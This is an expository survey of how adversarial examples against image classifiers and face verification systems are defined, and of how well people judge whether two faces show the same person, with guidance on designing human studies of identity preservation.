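The voting rule is part of the oracle, and it can change the result even when the judges and the pictures stay the same. Suppose each of five judges independently recognises a certain bird with probability 0.9. A majority will get it right 99.1% of the time, but all five will get it right only 59% of the time. Requiring unanimity makes each counted success more convincing but lowers their number by excluding pictures that most people can recognise.

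The choice of D, the oracle's domain, also matters. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) adopt Song and colleagues' definition but extend the domain to any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not. They test the label and the realism separately. For images generated against a classifier with guaranteed resistance to small pixel changes, people confirmed the intended digit 80% of the time. Workers asked to pick the generated image out of ten missed it about half the time, compared with the 90% expected if the images were perfectly realistic.

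Suppose a generative edit leaves a smeared ear on a face that everybody still recognises as Anna's. Dunn and colleagues would count the image as an adversarial example, while Song and colleagues would exclude it if the smear made it look unreal. The broader definition suits an attack on an automatic photo search, where nobody inspects the image. If an official will inspect the picture, as in a passport application, the attacker also needs it to look real.

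### When the oracle changes its answer and the model does not

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when it ought to change it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the term invariance-based adversarial example for an altered input x* with

f(x*) = f(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x)

To produce such images, they built a network that can run backwards, so that its outputs and the information it normally discards together determine the whole input. They combined the outputs for one photograph with the discarded information from another. The resulting image resembled the second photograph but produced exactly the first photograph's outputs for all 1,000 classes. A different procedure had a similar effect on a standard network, which can't run backwards.

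The same image can be an example of this kind of failure or the usual one. Suppose people read x* as a 5 and the classifier reads it as a 3. If the attacker started from a 5, the classifier was too sensitive, because it changed its answer when the digit hadn't changed. If the attacker started from a 3, the classifier was too insensitive, because it kept the same answer after the digit changed. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the key difference is the starting point. Under label inheritance, the evaluator therefore records an error if the attack began with a 5 and a correct answer if it began with a 3.

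*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the oracle an extra answer, ⊥, for inputs that nobody can label. An invariance-based example must then have a new label other than ⊥, so a digit scribbled over until it is illegible doesn't count. The paper also restores the limit on the size of the edit, because without it any ordinary 8 that the classifier misread as a 3 would be an invariance-based example of every 3.

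A classifier that gives the same answer to everything never changes its answer under attack. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this extreme case to show that resistance to small changes isn't sufficient. In face verification, a system that always answered "same person" would have 100% robust accuracy in a dodging test. The paper also describes a less obvious case, a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a cut-off at half brightness. Most small changes don't move a pixel across the cut-off, so the classifier resists them well. But a 1 and a 4 can become the same black-and-white image if the strokes that distinguish them are faint enough.

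### Distance-oracle misalignment

Tramèr and colleagues argue that resistance to changes within a norm limit can't prevent both failures. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input with a different label. Pixel norms don't meet this condition.

Suppose the nearest image that people would read as a different digit lies at distance 5 from x, while another image, at distance 8, still shows the original digit. If the model keeps its answer only within a radius below 5, it may still be too sensitive and misread the image at 8. If it keeps its answer up to a radius of 5 or more, it is too insensitive and must misread the image at 5. A good model could still read both images correctly, but no radius guarantees that it will.

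Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a better distance, one aligned with the oracle, is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. Given an aligned distance, we could store one labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest example, which would always be correct. An aligned distance between faces would therefore give us a perfect face recognition system. Without one, an evaluator can still choose a budget small enough to preserve identity in every image, but that budget will also exclude many changes of pose, lighting or age that preserve identity.

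To measure how often norm limits fail, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Their automatic method found the training image of a different digit that was closest to the test digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moved the test digit towards that image within the norm limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an image as changed when at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit.

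| Alteration | Images people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A limited number of pixels, automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 of the brightness range, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 of the brightness range, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 of the brightness range, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 of the brightness range, by hand | 88% |

The successful alterations in the second row changed about 26 pixels on average. The 55% may be slightly off, because the paper also reports 34 images that kept their old label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 images instead of 100. Confusion about handwriting can't explain the changes in label, because all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

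One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to label at least 87% of the test set correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic alterations of that size, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade alterations, its agreement with the human labels fell to 12%. The guarantee is valid, but it covers only agreement with the original labels, many of which people no longer accepted after the images were altered.

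Classifiers trained to resist attacks also agreed with people less often than an undefended one did. When automatic alterations of up to 0.4 changed people's answers, the undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time. One defended model agreed 8% of the time, although its published robust accuracy for alterations of this size was 60%. These percentages come from a few dozen images, but the undefended network did better than every defended model in all three automatic tests.

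Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off in a small network. Training against ordinary attacks raised its accuracy on them from zero to 88.9%, but lowered its agreement with people on the handmade digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. They then retrained the original network on 500 automatically altered digits. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% when the altered digits kept the labels of their starting images, but only to 95.0% when ten people chose the labels. Training on both ordinary attacks and human-labelled alterations gave a compromise, with 79.0% accuracy on the attacks and 71.0% agreement on the handmade digits.

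A few strokes separate a 3 from an 8, and a change of 0.4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 is about 102 levels out of 255. The digit results therefore provide little evidence about a change of 8 levels to a photograph of a face. They are more relevant to generative edits, which can alter the shape of a face as thoroughly as the alterations changed the digits.

### Definitions for pairs of faces

All these definitions concern a single image with one label, but in face verification the oracle has to judge pairs. Let O(a, b) be 1 if the oracle answers that images a and b show the same person, 0 if it answers that they show different people, and ⊥ if it can't tell. As before, C is the system's answer, x is the source image and x′ the altered one. Let r be an enrolled image of the source person and t an enrolled image of the target.

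If the system accepts the mated pair before the attack, so that C(x, r) = 1, the attack produces a dodging example when

C(x′, r) = 0 and O(x′, r) = 1

One judgement by the oracle is enough. If observers still see the source person, the system was wrong to reject the pair.

If the system rejects the non-mated pair before the attack, so that C(x, t) = 0, the attack produces an impersonation example when

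C(x′, t) = 1, O(x′, r) = 1 and O(x′, t) = 0

This requires judging both that the face is still the source person's and that it isn't the target's. With single labels or recorded identities, one judgement would cover both, because an image labelled "Anna" can't also be labelled "Ben". But observers who compare pairs of faces can answer "same" for both people, as they may for a morph. An evaluator who asks only whether the face still looks like Anna will therefore miss cases where it now also looks like Ben.

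Once the system accepts the altered image as the target, there are four possible results, leaving aside ⊥:

| Still the source? | Also the target? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The system has made an error that people don't make |
| Yes | Yes | The face resembles both people, and observers agree with the system |
| No | Yes | The face has become a likeness of the target, and observers agree with the system |
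| No | No | The system is wrong, but the edit hasn't preserved the source's identity |

The faces that Kim and colleagues generated are closest to the last row, because they have no source person whose identity an edit could preserve.

### An edit that people also mistake for the target

This example uses invented figures for the earlier path from Anna's internal code to Ben's in a hundred small steps. The system starts accepting the image as Ben at step 45. Observers start seeing Ben at step 55 and stop seeing Anna at step 60. With the inherited label "Anna", all 56 images from step 45 to step 100 count as successful impersonations, but only the ten from step 45 to step 54 meet the definition. From step 55 onwards, the edit works as a disguise, because observers would also accept the face as Ben's.

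The same path contains dodging examples. If the system stops matching the image to Anna at step 40, 61 images count as successes under label inheritance, but people still see Anna in only 20 of them. In the other 41, people also judge that the face isn't hers.

Label inheritance can also hide the system's errors. Suppose the system kept matching the image to Anna until step 70. Between steps 60 and 69, observers would no longer see her, so the system's answer would be wrong according to them, yet these images would count towards robust accuracy. They are invariance-based examples for pairs, with C(x′, r) = 1 and O(x′, r) = 0. Robust accuracy under a large generative edit, such as the 46% average in *STYLEAT*, could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether faces that people no longer match to the source are more common among the pairs the system accepts or among those it rejects.

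### Whether a security evaluator should care

A border agency that needs only the recorded identity has little reason to ask whether an officer would also have mistaken Anna for Ben. Gilmer and colleagues likewise object to treating human perception as a universal constraint on attacks. They ask instead what the attacker needs to achieve in a particular setting and whether anyone is watching.

In one scenario described by Gilmer and colleagues, cameras search for people banned from a building while guards look out for suspicious behaviour. The guards don't know the banned people's faces, so an attacker can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face, whether or not it resembles the attacker's own. In another of their scenarios, the attacker must pass as a particular authorised person at a checkpoint, where a guard might compare the attacker with the photograph that the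 system returns. They argue that a good prosthetic disguise would be more useful there than the adversarial eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues, because the frames fool only the software and the disguise would also fool the guard.

Suppose 100 people in disguise attempt an impersonation, the system accepts 60 of them, and observers would also accept 25 of those 60 as the target. All 60 get through an unattended gate, but only the 25 get through a gate with a guard who judges faces as the observers do. The guard stops the other 35, which are errors that only the system makes. The definition of an impersonation example excludes the disguises of the 25, so an evaluator who reported only the 35 would leave out every attack that works at the guarded gate.

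This argument holds only if a person can wear the disguise. An edited file that looks exactly like Ben doesn't show that Anna could look like him in front of a camera. If a service accepts uploaded files, she could upload a photograph of Ben without any adversarial method. The weakness would then be that the service doesn't check for a live face, and a more robust recognition network wouldn't fix that.

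Some attackers do need to preserve identity, so the definition of a dodging example describes what they want. People who alter their own photographs to avoid face searches usually want friends to recognise them. Gilmer and colleagues give a malicious example, in which someone posts compromising images of a victim and tries to evade an automatic filter. The harassment fails unless the victim remains recognisable.

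Separating the two kinds of error helps a developer decide what to fix, even when the attacker doesn't care what people see. In the example with 100 attempts, the observers told the attacker from the target in 35 of the accepted cases, so those images contained enough information to distinguish the two people, and a better network could in principle use it. In the other 25, the system would need information that the observers missed or didn't have, such as fine skin texture or a depth measurement.

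## How well people judge whether two faces are the same person

The definitions for pairs of faces need an oracle that can tell whether two images show the same person. People make mistakes in this role, and researchers measure those mistakes by showing them unaltered photographs with recorded identities. The error rates depend heavily on who the observers are, how hard the pairs are, and whether the observers know the faces.

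### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

People recognise their friends in bad photographs, from odd angles and in poor light, but they are much worse at this with strangers. *More than a sum of parts* describes an experiment in which participants matched photographs of faces to poor-quality CCTV images. Those who knew the people in the images were right about 90% of the time, and those who didn't did significantly worse on the same images.

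*Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* describes another experiment, in which Jenkins and colleagues (2011) asked people to sort photographs of Dutch celebrities by identity. Dutch participants, who knew the faces, correctly sorted the photographs into two people, while British participants, who didn't, sorted photographs of the same person into several identities. Someone who doesn't know a face may therefore judge that two photographs of it show different people, even when no attack is involved.

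Observers who don't know a face can only compare the two images in front of them. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* reviews experiments by Megreya and Burton that support this. People who were good at matching unfamiliar faces were also good at matching them upside down, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, but their scores were only weakly related to how well they did on upright familiar faces. People become familiar with a face by seeing it vary. According to *Unfamiliar face matching ability predicts the slope of face learning*, they get better at recognising someone after viewing varied photographs taken on different days.

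The University of York's *Study reveals disguises are surprisingly effective* reports that disguises reduced people's ability to match faces by around 30%, even when the researchers had warned them about the disguises. Only participants who knew the people in the photographs reliably saw through the disguises.

Crowd workers who label images for an attack evaluation are nearly always judging strangers, because a face dataset can contain thousands of people and an evaluator can't find acquaintances of each one. Celebrity datasets are a partial exception, since some workers will know some of the faces. Unless evaluators ask workers which faces they know, the results will mix judgments of familiar and unfamiliar faces, which are quite different tasks.

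### Hit rate, false alarm rate, d′ and c

An observer's hit rate H is the share of mated pairs they call "same", and their false alarm rate F is the share of non-mated pairs they call "same". F corresponds to a system's false match rate, and 1 − H to its false non-match rate.

Like a recognition system, an observer can lower F by becoming stricter, at the cost of a lower H. Signal detection theory separates this strictness from the ability to tell the pairs apart. It assumes that each pair gives the observer an impression of similarity, and that the observer answers "same" when the impression is strong enough. If the impressions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, one for mated and one for non-mated pairs, then

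d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. An observer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The criterion c is the position of the observer's cutoff relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is positive when the observer tends to answer "different" and negative when the observer tends to answer "same".

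Suppose three observers each judge 100 mated and 100 non-mated pairs. The neutral observer calls 84 of the mated pairs and 16 of the non-mated pairs "same". Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, this observer's sensitivity, d′, is about 2 and their response bias, c, is 0. The other two observers are equally sensitive but use different criteria for calling a pair "same".

| Observer | H | F | d′ | c | Correct answers |
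|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 81% |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Lenient | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 81% |

The cautious and lenient observers are equally accurate overall but would make very different oracles. If 100 dodging images resembled the source person as closely as an ordinary second photograph would, the lenient observer would confirm 93 of them as the same person and the cautious observer 69. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, so an evaluator needs separate rates for same-person and different-person pairs.

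In many studies, participants give a rating instead of a yes or no, for example from −3 (surely different) to +3 (surely the same). Researchers often summarise the ratings with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random mated pair gets a higher rating than a random non-mated pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Under the same assumptions, d′ equals √2 · z(AUC), so a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92.

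### Untrained people and passport officers

The difficulty of the photographs can change the results as much as the choice of observers. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan et al., 2025) reviews several tests of untrained people. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, where both photographs were taken in one session with different cameras, 300 people averaged 89.9% accuracy. In the Kent Face Matching Test, which pairs a passport-style photograph with a less controlled one, with an average gap of about nine months between them, 60 people averaged 66%.

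Job experience doesn't seem to help much. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office. Students came to the officers' desks with a card number that called up a photograph of either themselves or a similar-looking student. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. By the formulas above, their d′ was about 2.6 and their c about −0.2. They made these errors even though the impostors were not close lookalikes, since the researchers had only 17 students of each sex to choose from.

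In a second test, officers and ordinary students compared new photographs with ones taken two years earlier or ones from current official ID. Neither group did clearly better overall. Together, they got 70.9% of mated pairs and 89.4% of non-mated pairs right, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.35. Accuracy was lower on mated pairs possibly because people come to look less like their old photographs over time, but no more like anybody else's. On the short Glasgow test, the officers scored 79.2%, against a norm of 81.3%. Length of service did not predict accuracy on any of the three tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right.

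### Forensic examiners and super-recognisers

Two groups do better than the general public. Forensic facial examiners are trained professionals who compare faces and may give evidence in court. Super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of seven super-recognisers on two tests with published results for examiners and students.

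| Test | Students | Examiners | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person Identification Challenge Test | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Candidate-list test | 46% | 69% | 76% |

The first test uses difficult pairs of photographs that also show the body. In the second, participants see one face and a list of similar faces that recognition software has found, and decide which, if any, shows the same person. The original version drew the eight most similar photographs from more than a million passport images, so random guessing would rarely succeed. In both tests, the super-recognisers clearly beat the students, but their lead over the examiners was not statistically significant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than students.

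Examiners need time to show their advantage. On a third test, they were no more accurate than students after viewing the faces for two seconds, but were more accurate after 30 seconds. Super-recognisers were already accurate after two seconds. Examiners seem to rely on comparing features slowly, one at a time, so an evaluator who shows them images for only a few seconds would waste their expertise.

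The label "super-recogniser" covers a wide range of ability. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, screened 1,600 Australian police officers with three tests. Officers who met a strict cut-off on every test later averaged 73.4% on the candidate-list test, compared with 65.4% for a larger group whose average score across the three tests met the cut-off. Nobody in either group got everything right. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, tested Berlin police officers on authentic forensic material. The 68 officers who met laboratory criteria for super-recognisers did better as a group than the other 202, but the laboratory tests did not predict individual performance very well. According to the same paper, researchers still don't agree on who counts as a super-recogniser.

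### Comparing people with algorithms

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave five groups of people and four algorithms the same 20 pairs of face images, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people. They chose pairs that had been hard for earlier participants and older algorithms.

| Group | Median AUC | Algorithm | AUC |
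|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 0.93 | From 2017, second version | 0.96 |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 | From 2017, first version | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | From 2016 | 0.76 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | From 2015 | 0.68 |
| Students | 0.68 | | |

Facial reviewers are professionals who compare faces faster and less rigorously than facial examiners do. The students' median corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.7, and the facial examiners' to about 2.1. Some of that gap comes from the test conditions, since students took the test in one sitting, while everyone else had three months and could use image software. The difference between the fingerprint examiners' 0.76 and the facial examiners' 0.93 is a fairer measure of expertise with faces, because both groups had three months.

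Accuracy varied so much between individuals that a specialist job title doesn't guarantee a high score. Each of the three specialist groups had at least one member who scored below the median student, and every group except the students had at least one member with a perfect score. But a perfect score is easier to get on a test with 8 non-mated pairs than on an evaluation with thousands of images.

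In 2017, the best algorithm in this comparison scored slightly above the median examiner, and algorithms have improved since. On unaltered, good-quality photographs, a recent system is usually more accurate about the recorded identity than an untrained person. Human judgement can still serve as the standard for attacks that exploit features people ignore, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that people are right whenever they disagree with the system.

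### Confidence and agreement among experts

Turning ratings into labels requires a cutoff, and experts don't all use the rating scale in the same way. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the ratings from the 2018 study. Examiners most often chose +2 for mated pairs and −2 for non-mated pairs, while super-recognisers most often chose +3 and −3 and avoided the midpoint. An evaluation that counted only +3 as "same" would discard many of the examiners' correct answers, although the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

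Hahn and colleagues also measured agreement between each pair of members within a group using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Kappa averaged 0.48 among examiners and 0.26 among super-recognisers. By a common rule of thumb, the first value is fair and the second is low. Two super-recognisers could therefore easily label an altered face differently, even though each is accurate by ordinary standards.

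Studies conflict on which mistakes super-recognisers make with confidence. In an international proficiency test of 20 pairs, Towler and colleagues found that 31.8% of super-recognisers' errors were highly confident "same" answers about different people. Examiners made no such errors and answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for super-recognisers. In the 2018 study, super-recognisers made confident false "same" judgements about as rarely as examiners did, but made more confident errors than examiners on pairs showing the same person. The selection criteria may explain the difference. Ramon and Vowels criticise the 2018 study for accepting people who scored above average on any one of the published tests.

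### Pooling judgements

Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of their individual mistakes. In the 2018 study, the median AUC rose from 0.68 for one student to 0.88 for ten students' averaged ratings. It reached 1.0 with three super-recognisers or four examiners. Ten students together still did worse than a typical examiner working alone.

Averaging people's judgments helps more when their mistakes are more independent. If n equally able observers make independent errors, averaging multiplies d′ by √n. For ten students with an AUC of 0.68, this predicts an AUC of about 0.93, so the observed 0.88 suggests that some of their mistakes coincided. Averaging can't remove shared mistakes, so if a disguise or an edit misleads most people in the same way, a larger panel will give the wrong answer more consistently.

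Pooled judgments can be less accurate than the best observer's alone when the observers differ greatly in ability. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, combined the ratings of every pair among 73 people, who ranged from students to examiners. The more two people differed in accuracy, the less they gained over the better of the two (correlation −0.74). The same pattern held when the researchers combined each person's ratings with those of a face recognition network that had an AUC of 0.947. People whose AUC was up to 0.092 below the network's, or at least about 0.855, could still improve on its answers. For most people below that level, the combination did worse than the network alone.

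A network can add to human judgements because it makes different mistakes. In the proficiency test, the non-mated pairs that looked most alike to people tended to get the lowest similarity scores from ten networks, with an average rank correlation of −0.19. The test had only seven non-mated pairs, so the correlation may not be negative in other tests. Combining a person with a network makes sense for recovering the recorded identity, but less sense for measuring the perceived identity, because the result is no longer what people see. It could also bring the weakness under test into the labels, since an attack on one network may transfer to the network used for labelling.

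### False matches that people also accept

An evaluator of impersonation attacks needs observers who can reject a pair of faces after a system has accepted it. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on natural lookalikes, using four commercial algorithms and 801 untrained reviewers.

Different algorithms score similarity on different scales, so the researchers selected pairs by false match rate. For each algorithm, they computed the thresholds that gave one false match in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. From each of the three intervals between these thresholds, they took the three highest-scoring non-mated pairs, after removing twins. They added three mated pairs with scores above the strictest threshold. Each reviewer judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on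 a seven-point scale, with "not sure" counted as "different". Reviewers had no time limit and were not told the algorithm's decisions.

The reviewers recognised 67% of the mated pairs. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the non-mated pairs in the loosest interval and 21% in the strictest. For the loosest interval, z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.085) is −1.37, which gives a d′ of 1.81. The d′ fell to 1.70 in the middle interval and 1.24 in the strictest. A strict threshold lets through fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are the closest lookalikes, which people also find hardest to reject.

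The criterion c also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18, which Edakoth and colleagues interpret as a weaker bias towards "different". But the reviewers saw all the pairs in random order and didn't know which interval each came from, so they could hardly have adopted a separate criterion for each. Because the calculation uses the same hit rate H for all three intervals, c has to fall whenever the false-alarm rate F rises, so the change in c may be another effect of the closer resemblance.

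People were also better at catching the mistakes of some algorithms than of others. The last column below is calculated from the published values of d′ and c.

| Algorithm | d′, loosest interval | d′, strictest interval | False "same" answers, strictest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.92 | 1.31 | 16% |
| B | 1.94 | 1.19 | 24% |
| C | 1.73 | 1.06 | 29% |
| D | 1.73 | 1.44 | 17% |

All four algorithms had similar error rates, yet reviewers accepted almost twice as many of C's false matches as of A's or D's. But each figure in the last column is based on only three pairs. With about 200 reviewers per algorithm, the estimates for those pairs are precise, but the algorithm's other false matches may not be equally convincing. The design may also have encouraged "different" answers, since nine of the 12 pairs were non-mated.

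Better software can also make searches harder for human examiners. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a comparison by Clothier and colleagues of candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. The newer lists contained more convincing lookalikes, and examiners were worse at picking the right person and at noticing when that person was absent.

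These results are for pairs of people who naturally resemble each other. A pixel attack can raise the match score of two people who look nothing alike, and observers should find such pairs easier to reject. Natural lookalikes are probably a better comparison for generative edits that move a face towards the target. If untrained observers accept 21% of unaltered lookalike pairs as the same person, a similar rate for edited faces would not show that the edit changed who observers thought they were seeing.

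### Small and blurred images

To test how much detail people need, Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained participants 320 pairs of mugshots, each for up to 15 seconds. One photograph in each pair was sharp, and the researchers had reduced the other to 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels between the eyes. They chose hard pairs by using ArcFace to find pairs of the same person with low similarity scores and pairs of different people with high ones. They then ran ArcFace on the same images, with its threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000.

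| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 26.6% |

ArcFace was far more accurate than people down to 10 pixels but less accurate at 5. People's reported certainty fell only from 79.3% to 70.7% while their share of correct answers nearly halved, so observers' confidence is a poor test of whether an image is good enough to judge.

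The 35.9% accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people did worse than guessing, because they could answer "unsure", which seems to have counted as wrong. The certainty figure implies that at most 29% of answers were "unsure", so giving half credit for each would raise accuracy to about 50% at best. ArcFace had no such option, and at 5 pixels it accepted about 66% of non-mated pairs but only 19% of mated ones. A threshold set on sharp photographs may not suit tiny ones, and the pairs were deliberately chosen to mislead, which could push the scores the wrong way once the fine detail is gone. People did better than ArcFace at this size, but neither was accurate enough to serve as an oracle.

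The results also affect which version of an attacked image observers should see. In the standard alignment for crops of 112 by 112 pixels, the eyes are about 35 pixels apart, close to the largest size in the experiment. People who are shown the network's own input may see too little detail to judge a hard pair. Showing them a sharper version solves that problem, but they are then judging an image that the network never received.

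### Own-group effects

People tend to be better at recognising faces of their own race. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) defines this other-race effect as an interaction between the race of the observer and the race of the face, meaning that each group of observers does relatively better on faces of its own group. If every observer does worse on one set of photographs, those photographs may be harder. The usual explanation for the effect is that experience teaches people to rely on the features that best distinguish the faces they see most often.

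Even own-group judgements can be unreliable. *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023) describes a difficult test with faces of Black and White people. Untrained participants of both races did poorly, while two recent algorithms made no mistakes. Merino and colleagues cite a similar test with 105 participants, in which median accuracy was between 56% and 64%.

The effect of who is on the panel can be mistaken for an effect of the attack. If observers from one group find another group's faces harder to tell apart and answer "same" more often, they will confirm more dodging attacks on those faces and fewer impersonations, even if the attack works equally well on everyone. Comparing attack success between groups of faces therefore requires observers from each group, along with their hit and false alarm rates on unaltered pairs of faces from each group.

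### Which observers suit which claim

Untrained people are a reasonable stand-in for border guards when testing whether an attack would get past one, since the passport officers did no better than students. The test conditions matter more than the observers' occupation, so observers should see the images for about as long as a guard would, next to a reference photograph taken a realistic time earlier. They may still apply a different criterion from guards when deciding whether two faces match, because impostors are rare at a real border and common in experiments. Guards may also see the system's verdict before making their own, and Edakoth and colleagues warn that this could make them less likely to catch its errors.

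Observers who know the faces need to judge the output of a privacy tool meant to hide people from face searches while keeping them recognisable to friends. Strangers may think a harmless change of lighting shows a different person when a friend would still recognise the face, or they may accept a slightly altered nose that a friend would notice at once. An evaluator could recruit volunteers together with their acquaintances, or use celebrities and check that each observer knows them.

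Testing whether an image still contains enough information to identify the person requires the most capable observers available, ideally several examiners working independently with plenty of time. In the proficiency test, examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on 20 pairs, so 1,000 pairs would take each of them about 435 hours. Super-recognisers took 1.1 hours, or about 55 hours for 1,000 pairs. To reduce the experts' workload, an evaluator could have untrained people judge every image and send the experts only a sample. The sample should include some images on which the untrained observers agreed, because they can all agree on a wrong answer.

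## Designing a human study of identity preservation

Observers, however skilled, provide an identity label only when asked whether two images show the same person. Studies of adversarial images have mostly used this question and three others: whether an image was altered, whether it looks real, and which of several images is most similar to the original.

Suppose somebody swaps Ben's face into a photograph of Anna without leaving a visible trace. Observers would call the picture real and unaltered, but they wouldn't say it shows Anna. If coloured noise covers the original photograph instead, observers will notice the alteration at once and still recognise her.

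### Questions about alteration, realness and similarity

*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) tested four pixel attacks on faces from LFW. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, first saw an unaltered face and a heavily attacked one. Each worker then looked at ten faces and answered, for each, that it was digitally altered, that it wasn't, or that they couldn't tell. Eleven workers judged each image, and the majority answer became its label. The paper's "human accuracy" is the share of 100 images for which that label was right.

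At the same strength setting, the Bandits and Square attacks each fooled the network 99.8% of the time, but human accuracy was 54% for Bandits and 97% for Square. That difference matters to people who don't want their photographs to look damaged, but it doesn't measure whether identity was preserved, because the workers saw each face without a second one to compare it with.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether altered images look real to people. Its 346 participants rated photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of mostly everyday objects and animals, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each participant saw 50 unaltered images and 50 images altered by one of six attacks that set no limit on pixel changes.

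A small study can miss a real difference between the two sets, so finding no significant difference would not prove that an attack is imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which all six attacks failed. In this test, the researcher chooses the largest gap that wouldn't matter, here 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data show that the true gap is smaller.

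| Attack | Participants | Altered images | Unaltered images | Gap | Success against the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 74 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv | 61 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| NCF | 61 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DA | 50 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP | 50 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | 50 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |

Participants also gave unaltered photographs lower ratings when they appeared alongside images from AdvPP and ACA, the two attacks with the smallest gaps. A rating therefore depends partly on the other images in the session, so a baseline from a different session may not be a fair comparison.

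An attack's outputs can look real without preserving the original content. ACA, for example, had the second-smallest gap, yet Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. A face attack that worked this way could score well on realness while showing a different person.

Fazlija and colleagues chose 50 participants per attack based on a simulation. They drew 50 million random subsets of 50 people from each of the first three experiments and found that the mean ratings hardly varied. The simulation understates the variation, because any two subsets of 50 from a pool of 61 share at least 39 people. Mean ratings would vary more than twice as much across new groups of 50. The simulation also doesn't measure the equivalence test's power, which is how often a truly imperceptible attack would pass. Neither problem changes the result, because the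 gaps were more than five times the permitted size.

One of the six attacks, cAdv, had done well in an earlier study. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), workers saw an original image and its attacked version for three seconds and picked the realistic one. They picked the cAdv image 47.6% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. In the later study, participants spent about six seconds on each image and rated cAdv's images close to "definitely modified". The network attacked in that study had also been trained to resist attacks, which may have required larger changes to the images, so a human result for one version of an attack may not hold for another.

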